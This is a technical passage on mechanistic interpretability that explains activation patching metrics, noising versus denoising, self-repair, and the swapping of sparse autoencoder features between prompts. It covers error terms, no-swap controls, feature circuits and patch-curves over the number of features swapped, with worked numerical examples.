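Log-probability works well for unlikely answers but flattens out once the answer is likely. In the example above, going from 0.01 to 0.027 adds 0.98 to the log-probability, while going from 0.99 to 0.996 adds only 0.006. Scores based on rank or accuracy are coarser still, because they change only when the answer crosses a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda plot several scores for one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15 and shows no other change, while the probability jumps around layer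 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly. Someone who saw only the rank curve or only the probability curve might conclude that a single layer produces most of the effect.

A patch can raise the logit difference merely by damaging the model. The recipient usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so breaking the model lowers that answer's logit and raises the score. In the example with logit differences of 3 and −2, a patch that wiped out all information about the landmark might leave "Paris" and "Rome" with equal logits. The logit difference would then be 0 and the normalised score 0.4, although the patch carried no information about Paris. Checking the two logits separately, or the probability of "Paris", would reveal this.

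KL divergence doesn't depend on a choice of rival answer, and it penalises any departure from the donor's output, in either direction. This helps when some components work against the right answer, since leaving them out of a circuit can raise the logit difference above the full model's. But KL divergence also picks up changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several scores, which takes little compute compared with running the model, and they trust the logit difference most where the scores disagree.

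### Patching in two directions

The score also depends on which run receives the patch. Denoising puts values from a working run into a failing one and tests whether they restore the right answer. Noising does the reverse, testing whether values from a failing run break a working one. The failing run can be an ordinary prompt with a different answer, so noising doesn't require Gaussian noise. When each prompt has a right answer, the same patch can be described either way. For example, copying Eiffel Tower values into the Colosseum run is denoising if the question is what produces "Paris", and noising if the question is what maintains "Rome".

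Heimersheim and Nanda show with two small circuits that the directions can give opposite results. Components A and B feed a component C, which determines the output. A and B are both 1 in the working run and both 0 in the failing run. We patch only A:

| Circuit | Denoising A | Noising A | What A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 AND 0 = 0, no effect | 0 AND 1 = 0, output breaks | Necessary, not sufficient |
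| C = A OR B | 1 OR 0 = 1, output restored | 0 OR 1 = 1, no effect | Sufficient, not necessary |

An experimenter who used only denoising would miss both inputs of the AND circuit, and one who used only noising would miss both inputs of the OR circuit. Finding no effect when patching in one direction therefore doesn't show that a component is irrelevant.

A component can also be sufficient to restore the output while performing only a small part of the computation. In another of their examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. The failing prompt consists of random words. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its value from the working run already reflects everything the head did. Denoising the head alone fails, because the word "Peace" is still missing.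 Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third kind of circuit, in which C is the sum of A and B, and noising and denoising each detect both inputs. In GPT-2 small's two-name circuit, they label connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as additive. Cutting connections had roughly the predicted results. Cutting one AND connection did about as much damage as cutting two. Cutting one OR connection did little, and cutting two additive connections did much more than cutting one. The OR connections mostly came from heads with the same function, which fits the idea that they are backups. The labels depend on where each search stops. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, some additive connections will get the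 wrong label, so Chen and colleagues keep the two circuits equal in size.

Real components are rarely pure AND or OR gates, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a continuous version of the distinction. Let Y be the score of a run. Then

noising effect = Y(working) − Y(working, with A from failing)

denoising effect = Y(failing, with A from working) − Y(failing)

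They call the noising effect minus the denoising effect the interaction. It measures how much A's effect depends on the rest of the model. In the table above, it is 1 − 0 = 1 for the AND circuit and 0 − 1 = −1 for the OR circuit. It is zero for a sum.

In GPT-2 small, the interaction can be nearly as large as the effect. Over 1,000 pairs in which the failing prompt had three unrelated names, denoising name mover 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. Noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked it 12th. The reverse was true of the heads that detect the repeated name: noising ranked all nine of them and their helpers in the top 26, but denoising ranked only one there, because their signal is useful only if later heads can use it.

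The two directions agree better when the prompts are similar. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.92 when the failing prompt swapped the two names and 0.51 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction can't exceed the product of how much the component changes between prompts, how much the rest of the model's signal changes, and how sharply the later computation curves. Similar prompts are not always better, though, because noising would drop all four induction heads from the top 26 when the names are only swapped.

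The sign of the interaction is also not enough to identify a backup. Three heads that earlier work labelled backups for the name movers had OR-like interactions, but their effects barely changed when the name movers were patched out. Finding which components depend on each other requires patching them together.

### Self-repair

Backup components affect ablation too, making an important component look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate, which researchers call self-repair.

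Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by separating a head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the right token's logit, from the total change when they replace that output:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing the head lowers that logit by 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the model made up for 60 per cent of the direct loss of 0.5.

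In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small's two-name circuit, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight known backup heads had risen from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those eight at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Gong and colleagues then chose eight heads by how much each head's ablation effect grew once the name movers were gone. Holding these at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by 0.90, which suggests that the list of known backups was incomplete. The same selection method worked on other mechanisms, but its ranking there correlated only weakly with measured repair (0.12 on average).

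Self-repair varies too much for an average to correct the result for a particular prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70 per cent from McGrath and colleagues, but Rushing and Nanda, who tested single heads on ordinary text, found that the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model even did better without the head.

Self-repair can happen without a backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens that vector, so the model divides by a smaller factor, which enlarges everything that remains, including other components' support for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of the self-repair of direct effects. The effect also depends on the replacement value. They tested one last-layer head of Pythia-160M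 on the tokens where it mattered most. The scaling factor shrank on 91 per cent of those tokens when they inserted a value from other text, and on all of them when they inserted zero.

Later layers may also counteract earlier ones without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, and the average cosine similarity between their contributions was about −0.2. When the researchers changed one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted the strength of its correction. The next layer may therefore partly undo a patch to a layer's output. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so it may be a poor guide to how long a patch lasts in newer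 models.

### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Patching and ablation can disagree even in a model with no self-repair. Suppose a feature contributes β · α(x) to the logit difference, where α(x) is the feature's strength on input x and β is its effect per unit of strength. If nothing else in the model reacts to the change, then

effect of patching = β · (α_donor − α_recipient)

effect of ablation to zero = −β · α_recipient

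The patching effect depends on how much a feature's strength differs between the donor and the recipient, while the ablation effect depends only on its strength on the recipient. With β = 1, a feature with strength 5 on both inputs, perhaps one for questions about location, has a patching effect of 0 and an ablation effect of −5. A feature for Paris with strength 4 on the donor and 0 on the recipient has a patching effect of 4 and an ablation effect of 0. The two effects are equal only if the feature is zero on the donor.

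Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a theorem with these same two expressions and notes that neither limits the size of the other. The theorem covers ablation by editing the model's weights, but Khemais also proves that, for a single component, this is equivalent to making the corresponding change to its activation. The formulas therefore hold for both kinds of ablation, as long as the contributions are additive and the other components don't change in response.

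In an example from the paper, two components each contribute −0.5 on the recipient and 1 on the donor, and nothing else contributes. The totals are therefore −1 for the recipient and 2 for the donor, and the sign of the total decides the answer. Patching either component alone raises the recipient's total to 0.5 and changes the answer, which makes that component look decisive. Ablating either one alone raises the total only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same and the component looks dispensable.

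Khemais found a similar split in a small transformer trained on an artificial lookup task. Patching the output of the first layer's MLP recovered a median of 1.043 times the gap between the runs and changed the answer in 85 per cent of cases. After ablation of the weights feeding the same site, the model still answered 57 per cent of inputs correctly. Khemais attributes the overshoot to redundancy as well, but the example doesn't support this, because each patch in it recovers only half the gap (1.5 of 3). If contributions simply add up, a patch can overshoot the donor only if something else in the donor's run shifts the output in the opposite direction.

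Swapping a component's output and setting it to zero can also disagree in larger models. Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared the two in *Beyond Importance*, at the final token of factual prompts. GPT-2 small completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When they replaced the first layer's MLP output with its value from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell from 1st to 95th place among the predicted next tokens. Across their factual prompts, zero ablation ranked this MLP 9th of 24 components, while their method, which compares swapping with zeroing, ranked it 1st.

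Much of that effect came from the choice of donor. The Yahoo prompt is about who owns something and the Cologne prompt is about where something is, so the swap changed the question as well as the subject. When both prompts contained the same kind of question, the average effect of swapping this MLP's output, measured as a squared change in the logit difference, fell from 0.214 to 0.081.

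## Swapping sparse autoencoder features instead of whole activations

When an experimenter copies a whole activation, every difference between the donor and the recipient at that place comes with it. In the Yahoo and Cologne example, the swap changed the kind of question as well as the subject, and copying whole activations can't separate the two. With an SAE's features, the experimenter can try to copy some of the differences and leave the rest. The procedure is:

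1. Run the model on the donor and on the recipient, and store both activations at the chosen layer and token.
2. Encode both activations with the same SAE. This gives two codes, z_donor and z_recipient.
3. Choose a set S of features to swap.
4. Edit the recipient's code by giving each feature in S its strength from the donor's code. All other strengths stay as they are.
5. Turn the edited code back into an activation, insert it into the recipient's run, and let the model compute the later layers.

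There are two ways to carry out the last step. They give different results because an SAE rarely reconstructs an activation perfectly.

### Keeping or discarding the error term

Version A starts from the recipient's own activation and adds only the change that the swap makes:

h_A = h_recipient + D_S (z_donor − z_recipient)_S

D_S contains the decoder directions of the features in S, and the subscript on the bracket keeps only those features' strengths. Each swapped feature therefore adds its direction multiplied by its change in strength. The rest of the recipient's activation, including the error term, stays the same.

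Version B decodes the whole edited code, z′:

h_B = b + D z′

This discards the error term. The recipient's activation is b + D z_recipient + e_recipient, so the two versions always differ by exactly that error:

h_A = h_B + e_recipient

If S is empty, version A leaves the activation unchanged. Version B replaces the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, so the output changes even though the experimenter has swapped no features.

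As an example, take the three directions used earlier, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with b at zero. The recipient's activation is (2.1, 0.9) and its code is (2, 1, 0), which reconstructs to (2, 1) and leaves an error of (0.1, −0.1). The donor's code is (0, 1, 3). Suppose the model's answer depends on a margin, the first coordinate minus the second. Swapping the third feature raises its strength from 0 to 3, which adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4):

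| Run | Activation | Margin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched recipient | (2.1, 0.9) | 1.2 | |
| Version A, third feature swapped | (3.9, 3.3) | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Version B, nothing swapped | (2.0, 1.0) | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Version B, third feature swapped | (3.8, 3.4) | 0.4 | −0.8 |

Version B appears to give the feature a larger effect, but 0.2 of the 0.8 comes from discarding the error.

The edited code in this example, (2, 1, 3), has three active features, while the donor and the recipient have two each. Both versions of the feature swap can easily produce a combination of features that the model did not compute on either input.

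Even swapping every feature gives a different result from an ordinary activation patch, which inserts h_donor. Version A gives the donor's reconstruction plus the recipient's error, or h_donor − e_donor + e_recipient. Version B gives only the donor's reconstruction, h_donor − e_donor.

### The no-swap control

Version B therefore needs a no-swap control, a run in which the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation but every feature keeps its own strength. The effect of the swap is the difference between the swapped run and this control. In the example, the margin falls from 1.0 to 0.4, the same 0.6 drop as in version A. The match is exact only because the margin is a linear function of the activation. In a real model, removing the error can also change how strongly later layers respond to the swap, and subtracting the control doesn't correct for that.

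The control can change the output a lot. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found that replacing the layer-2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. If a swap were compared with the unmodified model, its measured effect would include the damage from reconstruction.

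An SAE with a good reconstruction score can still change a model's behaviour substantially. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, ran this control on two models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Without the SAE, OpenVLA completed 68 per cent of its simulated tasks. At layer 16, the SAE explained 99.9 per cent of the variance in the activations, yet inserting its reconstructions lowered the success rate to zero. At layer 31, with 99.5 per cent explained, success fell to 34.8 per cent. The other model, π0.5, kept a success rate above 95 per cent at every layer they tested, including one where the SAE explained only 95.9 per cent of the variance.

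Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models produce actions. OpenVLA writes each action as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 bins, so a small error can move a value into the wrong bin, and these errors compound over many steps. Its failed runs typically ended with the robot hardly moving. A test that scores a single next token would probably show less damage because errors can't compound, but how much less depends on the model and has to be measured.

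In version A, a run with nothing swapped should match the unpatched recipient apart from rounding, so it only catches programming mistakes. The reconstruction run is still informative, because if it changes the model's answer, the error term contains something that the answer depends on and that no choice of features can account for. Zhang and colleagues use version A but still require the reconstruction to leave the model's top token unchanged, with a KL divergence of at most 0.02, on both prompts of a pair. In their largest experiment, on Gemma-2-9B, 337 of 1,984 sentence pairs passed this test and also had correct answers and aligned tokens. The results therefore describe only a minority of the sentences, but the SAE is known to work on them.

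### One dictionary for both runs

Both formulas subtract or exchange strengths feature by feature, which makes sense only if each feature number refers to the same direction in both codes. Two separately trained SAEs don't meet this condition, because the order of an SAE's features is arbitrary. If we shuffle the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder in the same way, the SAE computes the same reconstructions with different feature numbers.

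Suppose a second SAE has learned the three directions of the example perfectly, but in the order (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0), (0, 1). The donor's code is then (3, 0, 1) instead of (0, 1, 3). Copying its third strength into the recipient's code gives the direction (0.6, 0.8) a strength of 1, and the margin falls by 0.2 instead of 0.6. Copying all three strengths and decoding them with the first SAE gives (3.6, 0.8), a margin of 2.8, while the donor's true reconstruction is (1.8, 3.4), with a margin of −1.6. The swap has moved the output the wrong way without producing an error message.

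In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. A feature for adverbs of frequency, such as "often", is number 1817 in one SAE and number 66 in the other.

Many features have no counterpart, so matching features by direction solves only part of the problem. Paulo and Belrose paired features to maximise their average cosine similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder vectors both produced that pairing, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the 32,768 features met this criterion, and 30 per cent did for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features appeared in only one SAE.

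Newer evidence is somewhat more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75 per cent of the others. Their test was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only decoder vectors, and their model and dictionary were smaller. Masking the features that reappeared almost every time damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than masking four times as many of the features that almost never reappeared.

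A feature in one sparse autoencoder (SAE) that matches no single feature in another may correspond to a mixture of several. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, wrote each decoder direction of one SAE as a combination of directions from another, trained from a different starting point. A single direction was enough for only 20 per cent of the first SAE's directions, so the rest can't be swapped one for one between the two SAEs.

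The simple solution is to encode both runs with the same SAE. This matters most when the donor and recipient come from different kinds of prompt, because training a separate SAE for each kind may seem natural, as in Chen (2025), *Is Chain-of-Thought Faithfully Reasoning in Large Language Models?*. A single SAE may reconstruct activations from one kind of prompt less well, but the no-swap control will show this.

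Both runs must also use the same encoding rule, because one dictionary allows several codes for the same activation. Zhang and colleagues study refitted codes, which keep the encoder's active features but adjust their strengths to minimise the reconstruction error. In the example, refitting would change the recipient's code from (2, 1, 0) to (2.1, 0.9, 0). If we refitted only one run, some features would differ between the codes because of the refitting, not the prompts.

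### The first feature patches

Cunningham and colleagues applied version A to the two-name task in 2023. The recipient was a sentence like "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and the donor was the same sentence with "Bob" replaced by another name, such as "Vanessa". They swapped the same set of features at every token in the residual stream at layer 11 of 24 in Pythia-410M. They scored each patch by the KL divergence between the patched output and the donor's output.

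ACDC, an automated search for the parts of a model that matter for a task, determined the order in which features were added to the set. It ranked features by their measured effect on 50 sentences, so that adding the next feature usually brought the output closer to the donor's.

The main comparison was with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Principal components also divide an activation into parts that can be swapped, but the method doesn't limit how many are active at once. SAE features reached a given KL divergence with fewer swaps and a smaller total change to the activations. Cunningham and colleagues also trained a dictionary without the sparsity penalty, and it did worse than the sparse ones. This second baseline shows that the sparse dictionaries did better because they were sparse, not merely because they came from an autoencoder.

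The comparison is reasonably fair because ACDC determined the order separately for each method. But the ranking used the measured effects of the patches, so the results show how few features suffice after a search, not how well someone could have picked them in advance.

With the sparsest dictionaries, the output stayed further from the donor's than with less sparse ones, even when many features were swapped. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to poorer reconstruction. As the formula for swapping every feature shows, the patched activation still contains the recipient's reconstruction error instead of the donor's, and larger errors can leave the output further from the donor's.

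They also traced a last-layer feature back through the network. The feature is for text in parentheses and raises the probability of a closing parenthesis. They chose 20 contexts in which it was strongly active, ablated each feature in the previous layer, and recorded how much the parenthesis feature weakened. Repeating this layer by layer gave a small tree of features, some of which respond to things that come before a closing parenthesis, such as dates and acronyms.

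### Circuits with error terms as nodes

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, extended this idea to whole models. They used SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and treated every feature at every token as a separate node in a network. They also made each error term a node. An error node can have an effect and belong to a circuit like any other node, but it is a whole vector with no interpretation.

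The tasks were four kinds of subject-verb agreement. A typical pair is "The teacher" and "The teachers", with the score log P("are") − log P("is"). With so many nodes to test, Marks and colleagues relied on a form of attribution patching. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation and dᵢ is the direction of feature i, the estimate for a whole activation splits into a sum:

g · (h_donor − h_recipient) = Σ (g · dᵢ)(zᵢ,donor − zᵢ,recipient) + g · (e_donor − e_recipient)

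Each term in the sum is one feature's estimated effect, and the last term is the effect of the error node. In the two-dimensional example, g is (1, −1). If the donor's activation is (1.7, 3.5), its error is (−0.1, 0.1), and the terms are:

| Node | Change | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| First feature | 2 → 0 | −2.0 |
| Second feature | 1 → 1 | 0 |
| Third feature | 0 → 3 | −0.6 |
| Error term | (0.1, −0.1) → (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.4 |
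| Whole activation | | −3.0 |

Without an error node, 0.4 of the effect would be unaccounted for. The sum is exact here because the margin is linear. In real models, Marks and colleagues found that a single gradient underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they averaged gradients at ten points between the two activations. They kept the nodes whose average effect exceeded a threshold, then used a similar method to estimate the effects along the connections between those nodes.

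To evaluate a circuit C, they set every node outside it to its average value and measured the score on new pairs:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the average score with only the circuit intact, m(M) is the full model's average score, and m(∅) is the score when every node is set to its average value. The formula therefore gives 1 for a circuit that performs as well as the full model. About 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma-2-2B. When Marks and colleagues used neurons instead, they needed about 1,500 in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B to explain half the behaviour.

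This comparison gives the features an unfair advantage, because one error node can carry as much information as a whole activation. Marks and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP layers did limited harm, but removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit could reach. The researchers also excluded the first third of each circuit from the evaluation, because early nodes mostly respond to specific words, and the new pairs contained different words.

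A second test gives better evidence for the features themselves. Ablating only a few of a circuit's features removed the model's ability to do the task, even with every error term left in place. Ablating neurons had the same effect only when hundreds were removed in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

Circuits small enough to read in full are much less complete. For sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees", Marks and colleagues chose a threshold that left 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, few enough to label by hand. In both models, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs, and others detect the end of the clause that separates the subject from its verb. Each circuit has a faithfulness of 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

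### What features add to whole-activation patching

An ordinary patch of the example activation would show only an effect of −3.0. The feature patches show that most of this effect comes from the first feature and some from the third, while the second makes no difference on this pair. Feature patches are more informative when the features have descriptions that an experimenter can check against other text, because the experimenter can then make a claim about what the model represents as well as where.

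Swapping a small set of features can be enough to change a model's answer. In an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues swapped 12 of 131,072 features between prompts with singular and plural subjects. The swap made the donor's verb more probable than the recipient's in 175 of the 304 inputs that had passed their checks. They had selected the 12 features using sentences that weren't in the test. They caution that they haven't established whether the effect is specific to these features.

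Marks and colleagues tested whether feature descriptions are useful in practice, ablating features instead of swapping them. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. On balanced data, the classifier matched the person's gender 87.4 per cent of the time and their profession only 61.9 per cent. A person then read the descriptions of the 67 features in the classifier's circuit and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Zeroing those 55 raised accuracy on profession to 88.5 per cent and lowered accuracy on gender to 54.0 per cent, close to chance.

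Ablating 55 neurons worked less well, at 75.5 per cent for profession and 73.2 per cent for gender, even though Marks and colleagues used the balanced labels to choose the neurons. The neurons that mattered most for gender also helped to identify the profession, so ablating them also removed some of the information about profession. Features separated the two kinds of information much better. Zeroing 55 random features changed almost nothing, but most of those were probably inactive.

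These advantages depend on the SAE. A feature patch can copy only what the SAE's dictionary contains, while a whole-activation patch also copies information that the SAE has missed. Researchers also dispute whether SAE features are the right units. Comparing a feature patch with a whole-activation patch at the same site shows how much of the total effect the features reproduce.

### The error term in current practice

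Two recent papers, by Zhang and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues, keep the error term. Jin and colleagues write the edit as the original activation plus the difference between two decoded codes, which is equivalent to version A. They use it to rescale features instead of swapping them, so a factor of 0 removes a feature and a factor of 1 leaves the activation unchanged. Keeping the error term matters for OpenVLA because, even at the best layer they tested, version B would have roughly halved the success rate before they changed any feature.

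But keeping the recipient's error also causes a problem, because that error was computed for the old code. The problem is most serious with TopK SAEs, a common type that keeps only the k features with the highest encoder scores and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the activation can replace one of the top k features with another. The code then jumps while the activation barely changes, so the error term must jump the other way.

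As an extreme example, suppose an SAE has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and keeps only one feature. The recipient's activation is (1.01, 1), so its code is (1.01, 0) and its error is (0, 1). The donor's activation is (1, 1.01), so its code is (0, 1.01) and its error is (1, 0). Copying the whole activation changes the margin by only −0.02. Swapping both features with version A gives (0, 2.01), which changes the margin by −2.02, about a hundred times as much. The recipient's error, (0, 1), makes up for the second feature being off, so when the swap turns that feature on, the second direction is counted twice.

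Li measured how often such jumps occur in public SAEs that keep 16 or 32 features per token, using SAEs for three small Pythia models. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. The features that switched on or off accounted for most of the change in the code. Their decoded contribution was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change in the activation, and the error term cancelled the excess. In a ReLU SAE, where features strengthen gradually from zero, those that switched on or off made up only 5 per cent of the squared change in the code.

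A more accurate prediction of the features can give a less accurate prediction of the model's output. Li changed single features at layer 3 of Pythia-70M and predicted the resulting feature activations at layer 4 in two ways. The standard method assumes that the same features stay active, while Li's method also predicts which ones switch on or off. For features set to zero, Li's method reduced the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121 of the true change. Li then inserted the predicted activations into the model, keeping the old error term, and compared the effect on subject-verb agreement with the real effect across 4,893 interventions. The standard method was off by 0.146 logits on average and Li's by 0.285, which was worse than predicting no change (0.237).

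Li's experiment inserts predicted codes rather than codes from a donor, and it covers only one task and one pair of SAEs. But the same cancellation can occur in a donor swap, because the difference between the two activations always equals the decoded difference between the codes plus the difference between the errors. An experimenter can check for it by swapping the error term alone, as Marks and colleagues do with their error nodes, and comparing the effect with that of the feature swap. If the two effects are large and opposite, the feature swap exaggerates a small difference between the runs.

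Another approach, used in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), replaces a model's MLPs with a network of features trained to approximate them, then traces how the features affect each other. The network only approximates the MLPs, so the results need checking against the original model. The forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes the usual sequence, which ends by testing the traced connections with interventions in the original model.

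### Token positions

An SAE encodes each token's activation separately, so a swap has to specify tokens as well as features. Cunningham and colleagues swapped the same features at all tokens. Patching one feature this way in a 15-token sentence can change up to 15 activations, and the effect may come from any of them.

When all sentences follow one template, Marks and colleagues treat the same feature at the subject and at the verb as two nodes, and average each node's effect over the examples. When the sentences have no common structure, they add up a feature's effects over all tokens before averaging. This makes results comparable across different sentences but doesn't show where the feature acts. A feature that raises the score by 1 at one token and lowers it by 1 at another would get a total of zero and drop out of the circuit.

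*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) accommodates sentences of different lengths by dividing each example into spans by role, such as the subject, and matching components by span instead of by token number. A language model can define the spans and apply them to a dataset. The resulting circuits had a better trade-off between size and faithfulness than those from earlier methods.

Zhang and colleagues match prompts more strictly. Their prompts have five words, and both prompts in a pair must have word boundaries at the same token positions and identical tokens after the subject. They then swap features at every token except the first and the last. Because the last token's activation is unchanged at the patched layer, the swap can affect the prediction only if attention heads in later layers carry information from earlier tokens to the last one.

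## Drawing a patch-curve: effect against number of features swapped

The effect of a feature swap depends on which features the experimenter swaps and how many. The swap between singular and plural subjects used 12 features, and that result alone doesn't show whether 6 would have had as large an effect or whether 24 would have partly undone it. To find out, the experimenter can repeat the swap with many different numbers of features and draw a patch-curve, which plots the effect against K, the number of features swapped.

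### The algorithm

For one pair of prompts, at one layer and one token:

1. Encode the donor's and the recipient's activations with the same SAE.
2. For every feature i, compute the difference in strength, dᵢ = |zᵢ,donor − zᵢ,recipient|.
3. Sort the features from the largest dᵢ to the smallest.
4. For K = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, give the first K features their donor strengths and leave the others alone.
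5. Turn each edited code into an activation, run the rest of the model and score the output.

The experimenter does this for every pair, averages the scores at each K, and plots the averages with an interval. Chen ranks features this way to compare prompts with and without written-out reasoning.

The curve can change only while K is below the number of features that differ between the two codes. If an SAE keeps 16 features per token, at most 32 can differ, however large the dictionary is. The curve must therefore be flat beyond K = 32, so seven runs per pair (K = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32) cover its whole range. If the swap covers several tokens, the experimenter should state whether K counts features or combinations of feature and token.

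The interval should reflect how much the result varies between pairs. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws the same number of pairs at random with replacement, recomputes the average curve, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the averages at each K. Every point on the curve comes from the same pairs, so errors at neighbouring points are related. To compare two curves, it is better to compute their difference on each pair and bootstrap that than to check whether their intervals overlap.

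### Why a single K can mislead

An experimenter who reports only one K may have tried several and kept the most impressive. Even if they tried only one, two rankings can tie at that K and differ greatly at the next. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) scores circuits at many sizes for this reason.

If an experiment needs a single K, the experimenter can choose it on separate data. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained a probe to recognise relations between words, such as "beagle" being a kind of "dog". They ranked SAE features by the probe's weights and tried values of K from 32 to 320 on the training examples. For the test examples, they used the smallest K that had given at least 90 per cent of the effect at K = 327 (1 per cent of the dictionary). That K was 256 for Llama 3.1 8B and 296 for Pythia-70M and GPT-2.

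Under this procedure, K can't be chosen to suit the test results. But 296 is about 90 per cent of 327, so the effect in the two smaller models was still growing near the limit, and a higher limit would probably have led to a higher K. The effect is also a change in the probe's output, not the model's, so it doesn't show how many features the model uses.

### The two ends of the curve

The left end of the curve, K = 0, is the no-swap control. The right end is the swap of every feature, which gives the donor's reconstruction, plus the recipient's error term if the experimenter keeps it. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the margin at the two ends is:

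| | K = 0 | Every feature swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Error term kept | 1.2 | −1.4 |
| Error term discarded | 1.0 | −1.6 |

Neither curve reaches −1.8, the value from copying the donor's whole activation. In a real model, even copying the whole activation may not reproduce the donor's output, because the activations at the other tokens are still the recipient's.

It helps to draw two horizontal lines on the plot, one for the whole-activation patch and one for the unpatched donor. The gap between the right end of the curve and the whole-activation line shows the effect of the SAE's reconstruction errors. The gap between the two lines shows how much of the donor's output the patched site doesn't account for.

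### Ranking rules

An invented example with five features shows how much the order matters. Each letter below is 1 if the experimenter swaps that feature and 0 otherwise, and the effect is the change in the logit difference towards the donor's answer:

effect = 2A + 3BC − D

Swapping feature A alone adds 2 to the effect towards the donor's answer. Swapping B and C together adds 3, but swapping either alone adds nothing. D subtracts 1, and E has no effect. Swapping all five gives 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. The differences in strength are 3 for A, 5 for B, 2 for C, 4 for D and 6 for E.

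Ranking features by difference in strength puts E first because it doesn't account for what later layers do with each feature. If effects are additive, a feature's effect is its change in strength multiplied by its effect per unit of strength, and this ranking uses only the change. Its advantages are that it needs no extra runs and doesn't use the outcome.

Attribution patching supplies the missing factor by multiplying each feature's signed difference by the gradient of the logit difference. The experimenter can also measure each feature's effect directly by swapping it alone. In the example, both rules give A a score of 2, D a score of −1 and the others 0. B and C get 0 because swapping either one has no effect while the other keeps its recipient value. More accurate gradient estimates, such as those of Zhang and Wang, would not help here, since the measured effects are also zero.

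Two other rules do find the pair. One averages the gradient over points between the two codes, as Marks and colleagues do. When all features are a fraction t of the way to their donor strengths, the slopes for B and C are both 3t, which averages 1.5. The other rule starts with every feature swapped and measures how much effect is lost when one feature returns to its recipient strength. B and C each score 3 under this rule.

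These are the resulting curves, with ties broken by difference in strength:

| Ranking rule | Order | K = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in strength | E, B, D, A, C | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Swapped alone | A, E, B, C, D | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
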